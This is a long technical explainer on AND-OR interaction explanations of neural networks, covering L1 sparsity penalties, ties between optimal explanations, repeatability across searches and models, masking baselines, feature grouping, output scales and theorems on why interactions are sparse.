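Discarding the small effects in step 8 is a harder test, because many small omissions can add up to more than ζ. Zhang, Ren and Lou kept only the 100 largest effects per input and added a constant to correct the average error. This approximation still had an R² of 0.997 ± 0.002 across their models, so the discarded effects mattered little overall. For an input with ten features, it describes 1,024 outputs with about a tenth as many numbers. But 100 is more than the average number of salient effects in any of their models, so this R² doesn't measure how well the salient effects alone approximate the outputs.

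### Penalising the effects directly

Zhang, Ren and Lou state the problem without γ or δ. Let h(S) be the sum of the effects that apply when the features in S are unmasked. They choose the effects themselves to minimise

Σ over S of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|, subject to |h(S) − v(S)| ≤ ε for every S.

This problem is equivalent to the previous one. If h is within ε of v on every masked input, then δ = v − h is within its limit, and one can compute γ from the AND effects as in the exact case. Conversely, any γ, together with any δ within its limit, gives effects that satisfy the constraint. The direct version is easier to read and avoids sign errors in γ. But the version with γ keeps the reconstruction within the tolerance at every step of the search, while a solver for the direct version has to enforce 2ⁿ constraints.

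The two versions set the tolerance differently. The earlier rule uses a fraction of the distance between v(N) and v(∅) for the input being explained, while Zhang, Ren and Lou set ε to 2% of the *average* distance over many inputs. Suppose the average distance is 5, but the distance for one input is only 0.5. At 2%, the earlier rule would allow an error of 0.01 on that input. The new rule allows 0.1, a fifth of the whole distance, so the error terms could absorb much of what the model does with that input. The earlier rule also has trouble with such inputs, because when masking everything leaves the output almost unchanged, the tolerance is close to zero and the error terms can no longer absorb any noise.

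## Whether the same interactions are recovered again

The search for a sparse split returns one list of AND and OR effects per input. If that list describes what the model computes, a second search on the same outputs should return the same list. Other models trained for the same task, and other inputs of the same kind, should also give similar lists.

### Two searches on one model

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* describes running the search twice on BERT-base and BERT-large, two sizes of one language model. Both models classified film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The two searches minimised the ordinary L1 penalty and differed only in the starting values of γ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The researchers kept the 100 largest AND effects and 100 largest OR effects from each search,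 then counted the sets that appeared in both.

| Model | Overlap of AND sets | Overlap of OR sets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

The paper summarises this as an overlap of only 21%, the highest of the four figures. Ten features have 1,023 nonempty subsets, so two random selections of 100 subsets would share about 10% of them. The AND overlap for BERT-base is barely above that.

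The comparison makes the searches look slightly less consistent than they are. Most inputs have fewer than 100 salient effects, so part of each list consists of effects close to zero, whose ranking is nearly arbitrary. But the paper also shows the five strongest interactions BERT-large gave for one sentence, and these differed between the searches too.

To show how one function can have several explanations, the paper uses

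f = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) + (x₃ AND x₄) + (x₄ OR x₅).

As written, f has four terms. With AND effects alone it has six, because x₄ OR x₅ becomes x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ AND x₅). This example can't explain why two searches disagree, because the penalty is 4 for the first explanation and 6 for the second, and a search that minimises the penalty should choose the first.

No other answer is as good as the four terms. As in the three-word example, an equally good answer could not contain any negative effects. With only x₁, x₂ or x₃ unmasked, f is 0, which rules out every OR effect except x₄ OR x₅. With x₄, x₅ or both unmasked, f is 1, which means the x₄ OR x₅ effect must be 1 and the single effects of x₄ and x₅ must be 0. The AND effects are then determined, because the AND decomposition of what remains is unique.

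### Ties

Since the penalty is convex, local minima can't be the cause, contrary to the paper's explanation. Either the best explanation isn't unique, or at least one search stopped before reaching it.

*Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in ℓ1 minimization* (2012) notes that an L1 problem with more than one solution has infinitely many, which form a convex set. Any weighted average of two solutions is therefore also a solution, so it is ambiguous which features matter. The simplest tie here is between a + b and (a AND b) + (a OR b), which are equal and each have two terms and a penalty of 2.

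The same exchange works in any optimal explanation that gives two words single-word effects of the same sign. If these effects are 3 and 2, one can subtract up to 2 from each and add the same amount to both the pair's AND effect and its OR effect without changing any output. The penalty also stays the same. If either pair effect were negative, the exchange could lower the penalty, so the explanation would not have been optimal. A sentiment model in which two words each raise the score on their own can therefore have a tie between optimal explanations, and the tie can involve some of the largest effects.

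Larger sets also have ties. For example, (a AND b AND c) + (a OR b) + (a OR c) + (b OR c) always equals a + b + c + (a OR b OR c), with four terms on each side.

In ordinary regression, ties are much rarer. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the LASSO has a unique solution if the predictor columns are in general position, which roughly means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Columns drawn from a continuous probability distribution satisfy this with probability one. The columns here are fixed patterns of 0s and 1s that record which masked inputs trigger each effect. They are not in general position, because a single word's AND column is identical to its OR column, and the columns for a, b, a AND b, and a OR b lie in one plane. Ties are therefore possible but not inevitable, and the three-word example 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c) has none.

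### Unfinished searches

Ties can't account for every difference between two searches, because two optimal explanations never give the same effect opposite signs. If an effect were +1 in one and −1 in the other, it would be 0 in their average. The average would have a lower penalty than either explanation, so neither could be optimal. An effect that changes sign between two searches therefore shows that at least one of them stopped before reaching an optimum.

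The search also has to remove large effects introduced by random starting values with variance 1. The alternating sums amplify these values just as they amplify noise, so with ten features the tenth-order effects start with a standard deviation of 32. The starting values alone produce an average penalty of about 10,700. For comparison, a classifier that is 99.9% confident has log odds of about 7. If the search stops early, much of what remains of the starting values is probably in the high-order effects.

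A linear program would show which cause is responsible, because it finds the true minimum penalty, which can be compared with the penalty each search reached. Two more linear programs can find the smallest and largest values of a given effect across all the best explanations. For a + b, the AND effect can be anything from 0 to 1, so the penalty doesn't determine it. In the three-word example, the AND effect of a and b is always 2. An effect whose range excludes zero is present in every best explanation, which is a much better reason to report it than its size in one run.

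Starting every search at γ = 0 makes the results repeatable, but it would do so even if the choice between tied explanations were arbitrary. For a + b, the search returns the description without interactions because γ = 0 is already optimal.

### Explaining several models together

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* proposes a different remedy: explain several models of the same task at once and favour the interactions they share, on the grounds that these are more likely to be real knowledge about the task than interactions found in only one model.

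For m models, the method puts the AND effects in a matrix with one row per set of features and one column per model, and the OR effects in another. It takes the largest absolute value in each row and minimises

Σ over S of [maxᵢ |I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + maxᵢ |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)|] + α · Σ over i and S of [|I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)|].

Here i runs over the models, and α is between 0 and 1. If two models have effects of 3 and 2, these add 3 to the first sum when they belong to the same set and 5 when they belong to different sets. The first sum alone would not penalize a model's effect for a set where another model has a larger one. The second sum, which is the ordinary L1 penalty on every model, discourages these smaller effects.

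The method also divides each model's γ(S) into a part common to all models and a part specific to that model. The specific part can't exceed half the average distance between v(N) and v(∅) for that model. This encourages similar AND-OR splits across models, on the assumption that well-trained models have them.

However, the limit is loose. In the three-word example, it would be 2.5 if that input were typical, while the best values of γ never exceed 1.5 in size. The specific part could then reach the best γ on its own, so sharing γ may affect how the search proceeds more than which explanations are available.

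The row maximum ignores signs, so effects of +3 and −3 receive the same penalty as two effects of +3. The paper's measure of overlap also ignores signs, so it would count the set as shared even though it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* uses a newer version that penalizes the largest positive and largest negative effects in each row separately, so +3 and −3 receive a penalty of 6 before the ordinary L1 term. That paper compares networks before and after pruning, and treats the sensitivity to γ as a problem that researchers must solve before making such comparisons.

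### What the joint penalty gained and cost

The original experiments paired BERT-base with BERT-large, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Extracting interactions from the two models jointly gave more overlap than extracting them separately. For one sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions when the joint penalty was used and 16 when it was not. Two random selections of 50 from all the AND and OR effects would share about one effect.

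Even the 16 shared interactions are a larger fraction than two searches on the same BERT model had in common. The comparison is loose because one side covers a single sentence and 50 interactions, while the other uses lists of 100. Still, it suggests that changing the random starting values can change an explanation as much as replacing the model does.

The jointly extracted lists were only slightly less sparse than those from the plain L1 penalty, and most effects were still negligible. Across six values of α from 0 to 1 on the BERT models, overlap fell as α rose, while sparsity hardly changed. The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of α.

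The joint penalty doesn't remove ties either. If two models both compute a + b, describing both with single-word effects gives the same penalty as describing both with an AND and an OR. The penalty makes the two models' descriptions agree, but it doesn't determine which description is right.

### How much sharing the penalty creates

The increase from 16 shared interactions to 25 came entirely from the method, because the two models and their outputs were the same in both cases. Separate searches sometimes miss real agreement because they describe the same behaviour in different ways, and the joint penalty recovers it. But the penalty can also create agreement between models that behave differently.

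Suppose one model computes a + b, adding the contributions of two words, and another computes only a AND b, which is nonzero only when both words are present.

| Effect | Model a + b, explained alone | Model a AND b | Row maximum | Model a + b, explained jointly | New row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a OR b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
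| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The joint penalty is lower for the second description of a + b, because the AND effect in that description adds nothing to the penalty. The ordinary L1 term is the same for both descriptions. The models therefore appear to share an AND interaction, although the first model can be described just as briefly without one.

Statisticians have found a similar danger in regression. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, studied a row-maximum penalty on several related regressions. The penalty was more statistically efficient than an ordinary LASSO when the regressions shared more than two-thirds of their non-zero coefficients, and less efficient when they shared less. That threshold needn't apply here, because the search for γ uses the outputs for every mask and doesn't aim to reduce the number of measurements. But the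 penalty can still hurt when the models have too little in common.

A direct control would be to rename one model's features at random before the joint extraction, so that "boring" in one model might line up with "camera" in the other. Any remaining overlap would come from the penalty and from chance. Without this control, findings that go against the penalty's bias are safer than those that agree with it. In the pruning study, the joint penalty favours interactions that survive pruning, so it is a less likely explanation for an interaction that disappears than for one that seems to survive.

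### Overlap without a joint penalty

There is good evidence that networks share interactions even when researchers explain each network separately. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang compared networks trained for the same task from different random initialisations, and networks with different architectures. They measured the fraction of one network's salient interactions that were also salient in the other. This fraction rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they raised the first network's salience threshold from 5% to 30% of its largest effect. For random sets of the same sizes, it was usually below 0.05.

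The threshold for the second network stayed at 5%, so the highest figures come from comparing a few very strong interactions in the first network with a longer list from the second. This is a reasonable way to test whether strong interactions recur, but it doesn't show that 95% of all salient interactions do.

The random control is also too easy to beat if salient interactions tend to involve few features. Ten features have only 55 sets of order one or two, so two random draws of 30 from these would share about 16 sets, or 55%. A better control would draw random sets with the same orders as the salient interactions.

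The same difficulty arises when overlap is used to measure generalisation. In *Technical Report*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a second network on the test data and call an interaction generalisable if it is salient in both networks with the same sign. They describe only the plain L1 penalty. Zhang, Ren and Lou applied this test to two VGG-16 image classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset. The second network shared over 70% of the strength of first-order interactions, but only 32.75% at order six. Ten features give ten single features and 210 sets of six, so chance agreement is much more likely at order one, and the lower percentage may be the more impressive. Zhang, Ren and Lou also followed the earlier paper's method for extracting shared interactions, so the joint penalty presumably raised both figures.

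### Interactions shared between language models

Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open language models, from the older BERT-large and Falcon-7B to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They used 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, they picked ten words and a next word that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

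The number of shared interactions per prediction ranged from 2 to 22, and the number of non-shared ones from 58 to 78. If each of two models had 80 salient interactions drawn at random from the 2,046 possible ones, they would share about three, half of them with the same sign. The highest count of 22 is therefore far above chance, but the lowest count of 2 is not.

The shared interactions were few but accounted for most of the net effect. Lou and colleagues measured this with κ, the absolute net effect of the shared interactions divided by the sum of the absolute net effects of the shared interactions and of the others. Between relatively advanced models, κ was 60.99% to 77.46%, even when the models came from different companies. They describe this as more than two-thirds of the prediction score, though the lower end of the range is below that. Older or weaker models had lower values.

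κ lets positive and negative effects cancel before it compares the two groups. Suppose the shared interactions add 3, while the others add 10 and subtract 9. Then κ is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, although the shared interactions make up only 3 of the 22 units of absolute effect. Lou and colleagues did find that the non-shared effects cancel heavily, and they interpret them as similar to noise. That may be right, but ties and unfinished searches would also produce interactions that appear in only one list.

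According to their pseudocode, Lou and colleagues ran the plain L1 search on each model separately, so the row-maximum penalty can't have produced this sharing. Choosing a next word that both models favour may have increased it somewhat. The most useful additional comparison would be between runs of the search on the same model with different starting values of γ. If two such runs share only 20 of 80 interactions, then 20 shared between different models is as much agreement as the method could detect.

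Zhang, Ren and Lou also report a high proportion of shared effects for two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen. Sharing was greatest at orders one and two. As with their image classifiers, they followed the method of the paper that introduced the joint penalty, so their results are weaker evidence that the models would share effects without the penalty than those of Lou and colleagues.

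### The same interactions in other inputs

To compare interactions across inputs, the features must mean the same thing in each input. Zhang, Ren and Lou therefore marked nine parts, such as eyes, nose and hair, in 50 photographs of faces with glasses from the CelebA dataset, and nine parts in 100 three-dimensional motorbikes from ShapeNet. For each category, they made a dictionary of the interactions that were salient in the most inputs. A dictionary of 100 interactions contained, on average, 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

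Nine features have 1,022 possible AND and OR effects, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10% of the salient interactions. This figure rises if the dictionary consists of the most frequent interactions in the same inputs it is tested on. But if each of 50 faces had 50 salient interactions chosen at random, the best dictionary of 100 would cover only about 22%, far below the observed 83%. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

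Small interactions could explain more of the coverage. Nine features have 45 sets of order one or two, which makes 90 AND and OR effects, so a dictionary of 100 could hold them all. If most salient interactions were that small, coverage would be high even if each face had different ones. High coverage by a much smaller dictionary would be more convincing, as would a comparison with random interactions of the same orders.

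Li and Zhang, who introduced the dictionary measure, found that 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones. They also found that, on average, an interaction pushed the output in the same direction in more than 80% of the inputs where it was salient. The lowest possible score is 50%.

They then trained networks to locate a device from the strength of its wireless signals, giving some of the networks wrong labels or noisy inputs. Both changes lowered the coverage and made the signs less consistent. Since the features and the method stayed the same, this is evidence that recurrence depends on what a network has learned. The evidence would be stronger if the interaction orders had been held fixed, because a network that memorises noisy examples may also have higher-order interactions, which a short dictionary is less likely to cover.

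## How masking, grouping and output scale change the result

Every decomposition starts from the outputs v(S), which depend on what replaces a masked feature, which parts of the input count as features, and which number is used as the output. Exact reconstruction holds for any of these choices, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that they were sensible.

### What replaces a masked feature

| Replacement | What it assumes | Typical problem |
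|---|---|---|
| Nothing (delete the word) | The remaining text keeps its meaning | The remaining words can form a new sentence, such as "Her acting fails to impress" |
| Mask token | The model treats the token as an unknown word | Many models never met such a token in training |
| Zero or mean value | The value carries no information | Black or grey patches can form new edges |
| Blurred patch | The information is in the fine detail | Coarse shapes remain |
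| Fixed vector in the embedding or an early layer | Later layers treat the vector as empty | The vector may match no real input |
| Random values from the data | The masked features don't depend on the visible ones | Impossible combinations |
| Random values that fit the visible features | One can model the data well | Correlated features appear to interact |

Most studies of interactions replace masked parts of the input with a fixed value. Kang and colleagues use a mask token. Zhang, Ren and Lou give every token in a masked phrase the same baseline embedding, and they fill a masked image block in an early layer with one fixed vector. For 3D objects, they move the points of a masked part to the centre of the object.

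Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work out what the choice does to a model with two numerical inputs, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂. If fixed baseline values b₁ and b₂ replace the inputs, the interaction is

β₁₂ · (x₁ − b₁) · (x₂ − b₂).

The interaction from a product term β₁₂x₁x₂ grows in size as each input moves further from its baseline. With β₁₂ = 1 and inputs of 3 and 4, baselines of 0 and 0 give an interaction of 12, baselines of 2 and 3 give 1, and baselines of 4 and 3 give −1. If the first baseline is 3, the interaction is zero, because masking the first input doesn't change it. For the same reason, an image patch that is already black can't take part in any interaction when masked patches are replaced with black.

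Averaging over values that fit the visible features can produce an interaction where the model has none. Suppose the model just adds x₁ and x₂, both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For the input (1, 1), the average output is 0 with both features hidden, 1.5 with only one visible, and 2 with both visible, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1. This interaction comes from the data, where each feature helps predict the other. A fixed baseline and independent random values both give zero here, so they are better suited to studying how the model combines its inputs. However, they make the model process combinations that rarely or never occur, as Fumagalli and colleagues note for random values.

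### Inputs unlike anything in training

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that masking can badly distort a model's predictions. An image model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, masking consistently pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

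They measure this bias by how much random masking changes the frequencies of the predicted classes. This measure probably overstates the problem, since a model should predict "healthy" more often when a tumour is masked. Their experiments cover predictions and single-feature scores but not interactions, though the effect on interactions can be worked out from the formulas. The output on the blank input, v(∅), enters the AND effect of every set with weight +1 or −1. If a model with ten features treats a completely blank image as a special case and outputs 1 more than it otherwise would, all 1,023 AND effects of nonempty sets change by +1 or −1. Among the OR effects, only the constant and the effect of all ten features change.

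A gradual drift in the output as features are masked can also change the AND effects. If masking adds an amount g(k) to the output that depends only on the number k of visible features, every pair gets an extra AND effect of g(2) − 2g(1) + g(0). This is zero when g is a straight line, but not in general.

Sridhar and colleagues compare several remedies for this bias. Retraining the model on masked inputs often reduces it, but the explanation is then of a different model. For XGBoost, a tree-based model, built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two medical datasets. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and applies a learned linear correction to its class scores, which often worked as well as retraining or better. A single correction of this kind can do little for interactions in those scores because, being linear, it only mixes the effects of the different classes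 and shifts the constants. Using a separate correction for each masking rate gave better results. This could remove a curved drift, but it could also add one, because they train the correction to restore the model's original answer even when the mask hides the tumour itself.

### Learning the baseline

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines the best baselines as those that give the fewest salient interactions, added up over many inputs. Its example is the function w·(x₁ − 2)·(x₂ − 3) with inputs 3 and 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either input makes the product zero, so the whole explanation is one AND effect of w. Baselines of 1 and 1 instead give a constant of 2w, effects of −4w and −3w for the single features, and 6w for the pair. In general, m wrong baselines can turn one such effect into as many as 2ᵐ.

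Counting all the interactions takes too long for images, so the practical method is to penalise changes in output when one feature is unmasked and few others are visible. The reasoning is that wrong baselines mostly break a high-order effect into low-order ones.

The replacements were compared on 20 images from each dataset. The score for each replacement was the interaction strength left in partly masked images minus the strength in white noise, all divided by the strength in the original images. A lower score is meant to be better.

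| Replacement | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that fit the visible features | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the simple replacements for masked inputs, the mean works best for digits and worst for photographs, so none is reliable for every kind of image. The good result for learned baselines is less informative because training them had already reduced interaction strength.

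The tests with known answers have a similar weakness. The method recovered about 98% of the correct baselines on 100 random functions of inputs that are 0 or 1, and 87% to 92% on functions from an earlier study. But a baseline counts as correct if it switches a planted pattern off, which is close to the definition the method optimises. The tests therefore show that the optimisation works, but not that the baseline with the fewest interactions represents the absence of a feature.

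The baseline that gives the fewest effects can differ from the one people would regard as "missing". Suppose a model adds 3 to a patient's risk score if at least one of two symptoms is present, and all four combinations are equally common. With "no symptom" as the baseline, the four kinds of patient have five non-zero AND effects in total, not counting constants. With "both symptoms" as the baseline, they have one, an effect of −3 for patients with neither. Choosing the baseline with the fewest effects therefore gives an explanation that is correct and short, but few doctors would regard having both symptoms as the absent state.

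For a single input, setting the baseline equal to the input removes every interaction. Ren and colleagues guard against such trivial solutions by keeping each learned baseline within a tenth of a standard deviation of the feature's mean. On 20 samples from a TV news dataset, baselines learned within this range still produced fewer strong interactions than the mean did.

Learning baselines that make interactions sparse is not circular as a way to pick a convention, but it becomes circular if the sparsity is then presented as a discovery about the network. Learning the baselines on some inputs and counting interactions on others would help a little, though the baselines would still favour sparsity. A fairer test would repeat the procedure on a randomly initialised network, or also report the counts for an ordinary baseline.

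### What counts as a feature

A feature can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence, a whole document or an image patch. Kang and colleagues use words as features for film reviews and sentences for questions about several Wikipedia articles. Larger units require fewer masks, but they also change the interactions.

Merging a and b into one unit u means masking both or neither. For any set R of other features, the new AND effect is

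I′({u}∪R) = I({a}∪R) + I({b}∪R) + I({a, b}∪R),

because the three effects on the right now apply together. With R empty, the interaction between a and b becomes part of the unit's own effect. In the three-word model 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c), merging a and b gives the unit an effect of 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, and the AND bonus no longer appears as an interaction. The unit still has an interaction of −3 with c. Merging b and c instead gives the unit an effect of 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 and an interaction of 2 with a, so the redundancy disappears.

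Effects can also cancel when words are merged into one unit. In the idealised model of "never fails", each word has an effect of −2 and their interaction has an effect of +4, so the merged phrase has an effect of zero. Zero is the correct effect of removing the whole phrase, but it hides the double negative. Merging also lowers the order of an interaction. "Take it easy" has order three when each word is a unit and order one when the phrase is a unit, so counts by order aren't comparable between studies that use different units.

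Grouping features after the calculation avoids this loss. Ren and colleagues first compute the effects, then look for features that often occur together in the strong ones. If x₅ and x₆ often appear together, they draw the pair as one node in a graph and describe {x₄, x₅, x₆} as x₄ plus that node. This simplifies the graph without changing the effects.

### Choosing ten features

The other way to limit the number of masks is to choose about ten features and never mask the rest. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, did this with passages of at least 30 words, choosing ten meaningful words from each. An advantage is that the text around the masks stays intact and the masked inputs are less strange.

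However, the measured effect of each set still includes its interactions with the unmasked words, which act as a fixed context. Suppose b is always visible in the three-word model. Then a has an effect of 2, because the AND between a and b now counts as an effect of a alone, and c has no effect. If b is always masked instead, a has no effect and c has an effect of 3.

Analyzing only ten chosen words also lowers the apparent order of interactions. A six-word interaction with only two of its words among the ten appears as an order-two interaction. Findings that high-order interactions are rare in long texts may therefore be partly due to this selection, though less so if the chosen words include most of the important ones.

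Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest choosing the features with the largest Shapley values. This is reasonable for a first look, but it can miss a feature whose interactions cancel out in its Shapley value. They also dropped passages where the model predicted a word like "the" and passages where unmasking the ten words raised the output by less than a threshold of 1 to 3, depending on the model. Their results therefore describe predictions that clearly depend on the chosen words.

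In a check on images of handwritten digits, the interactions stayed about equally sparse when the image parts were enlarged from 3×3 pixels to 5×5 and 7×7. Similar sparsity doesn't show that the same interactions were present at each size.

The choice of features can differ even within one paper. Zhang, Ren and Lou count interactions between ten chosen blocks in photographs, but they test the conditions that their theory of sparsity requires after merging neighbouring blocks into 13 features that cover all 25 blocks. The test and the counts therefore concern different functions v.

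### Which number counts as the output

Suppose a model gives an answer log odds of −4 when two features are masked, and each feature adds 2.

| Output | Both masked | One visible | Both visible | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| Log probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The features don't interact on the log-odds scale, but they reinforce each other in probability and look partly redundant in log probability. All three results are correct. The interaction in probability also depends on the starting point. If the log odds are instead 0 with neither feature, 2 with either one and 4 with both, the interaction is −0.28, because once one feature is present, the other can raise the probability only a little further.

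Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. If a raises the output when b is masked and lowers it when b is visible, the interaction is negative on every such scale. "Never fails" shows the same pattern with the signs reversed, so it is much stronger evidence of an interaction than a pair of words whose combined effect merely differs from the sum of their separate effects.

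With several classes, the raw score (logit) of one class and its log odds can also have different interactions. Suppose the correct class and two rivals all start with a logit of 0, and one word raises the first rival's logit to 2 while another raises the second rival's to 2. The correct class's logit stays at 0, and no logit has an interaction. But the log odds of the correct class have an interaction of about +0.87, because raising the second rival's logit lowers them less when the first rival's is already high.

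For generated text, Kang and colleagues use negative log-perplexity, the average log probability per token of the original answer. If an interaction affects only one token in a 50-token answer, averaging divides its effect by 50. The interaction may then fall below the threshold even if the answer's correctness depends on that token.

Log odds are a sensible default for classifiers because they have no floor or ceiling that could create interactions. But they magnify changes in probability that are too small to notice. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts about as much as a change from 0.5 to 0.91. Someone who cares how often a model gives a harmful answer may well prefer probabilities.

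### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score single features, on the grounds that such scores mean something only relative to the assumptions behind them. Interactions depend on more choices, so a report of them should state at least:

- what replaces a masked feature, in which layer, and which inputs the researchers used if they learned it
- the outputs on the original and the fully masked input, which show whether the "blank" input is anywhere near neutral
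- the features, the rule for choosing and grouping them, and what happens to the rest of the input
- how many inputs the researchers discarded, and why
- the class, word or text whose score they explain, and the scale of that score
- the kinds of effects allowed, the error tolerance and the threshold for salience
- which of the main interactions remain with another replacement and on another output scale.

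The last item is the most worthwhile. For a single class or word, switching between log odds, probability and log probability requires no new runs of the model. With ten features, trying a second replacement value for the masked features requires only 1,024 more runs.

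## Why and when interactions are sparse

The searches described so far return a few dozen salient effects out of one or two thousand. Two theorems from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University are meant to explain why. Both start from the network's average output as more features become visible. That average is easy to measure, but it only weakly limits the number of interactions.

### From average outputs to sums of effects

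Ren, Gao and colleagues work with AND effects and measure every output relative to the blank input, u(S) = v(S) − v(∅). Let ū(m) be the average of u over all masked inputs with exactly m features unmasked. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- No interaction has more than M features, where M is less than n.
- The average output never falls as more features become visible, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
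- Masking lowers the average no faster than a polynomial does, so ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) for some constant p.

If p is 1, half of the features give, on average, at least half of the full rise in output. If p is 2, they give at least a quarter, and if p is 10, they are guaranteed to give only about a thousandth.

Now let A(k) be the sum of all AND effects of order k. A random set of m features contains any given set of k features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

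ū(m) = Σ over k of [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k).

In the three-word model 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c), the single-word effects sum to 6 and the pair effects to −1. With two words visible, the formula gives 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 = 11/3, which is the average of the outputs 5, 3 and 3.

The assumptions keep each average between 0 and mᵖ · ū(1). Solving the equations for the sums then gives

A(k) = C(n, k) · Σ from j=0 to k of (−1)^(k−j) · C(k, j) · ū(j).

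Limits on the averages therefore become limits on the sums. Ren, Gao and colleagues express the result in powers of n, with A(k) growing like n^(p+δ) times ū(1). The weak point is δ, which has no fixed maximum because the formula for its upper limit in the theorem divides by a number that can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Why limited cancellation is needed

A limit on the sum of the effects doesn't limit how many there are. For example, ten features have 45 pairs. Adding an effect of +1 to 22 of them and −1 to another 22 leaves A(2), and therefore every average, unchanged. The assumptions about averages can't rule out these 44 added interactions.

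The theorem deals with this through a ratio,

η(k) = A(k) / Σ over |S|=k of |I(S)|,

which is ±1 if all effects of order k have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. The number of order-k effects of size τ or more is then at most

|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

This inequality holds for any list of numbers, so it doesn't depend on the three assumptions. A(k)/η(k) is the total absolute effect at order k. If the absolute effects at an order total 10, for example, at most 100 of them can be 0.1 or larger.

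Ren, Gao and colleagues say that when their theory's conditions hold, it guarantees sparsity without anyone having to compute the interactions. One can check the assumptions about averages with little computation, by sampling some masks of each size. But calculating η requires the effects themselves, and anyone who has computed those can count them directly.

### Three language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs used for question answering. They masked ten words per passage and used three language models from 2022 and 2023. They counted an effect as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest effect for that passage. The values of p come from the published version of the paper.

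| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages whose average output never falls | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient AND effects in those passages | 29.06 ± 52.46 | 50.71 ± 40.35 | 30.16 ± 26.22 |
| Salient AND effects in the other passages | 42.67 ± 38.87 | 79.71 ± 59.43 | 65.94 ± 69.99 |
| Salient AND effects up to order nine | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
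| Upper bound on that number | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

These counts are small compared with the 1,023 possible effects, but they vary a lot between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so at least one passage must have had more than 120 salient effects.

The passages that fail the monotonicity assumption have more interactions, as the theory suggests. Their interactions are still fairly sparse, so the assumption isn't necessary for sparsity. The share of passages that satisfy it is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had dropped passages where the ten words raised the output too little. A passage with a large overall rise is more likely to have an average that never falls along the way.

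They set M to 9. With ten features, that excludes only the set containing all ten and allows the other 1,022. A cap of M = 3 would have allowed only 175 sets, so the explanation would have been fairly short in any case. Even the weak cap seems not to hold for some passages. Leaving out the ten-feature effect lowers the average count of salient effects for OPT-1.3B from 29.06 to 28.73. If both averages cover the same passages, that effect was salient in about a third of them for OPT-1.3B, 18% for LLaMA-7B and 3% for Aquila-7B.

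The upper bounds are between four and seven times the real counts. If they use the measured η, each bound is the total absolute effect divided by the threshold, so multiplying the bound by the threshold gives the total. For OPT-1.3B, that total would be about ten times the largest absolute effect. This is useful to know about the model, but it is a measurement and doesn't depend on the assumptions about averages.

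Tests at a single value of n cannot show that the number of interactions grows polynomially, because a polynomial and an exponential can have similar values at that point. At n = 10, for example, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024.

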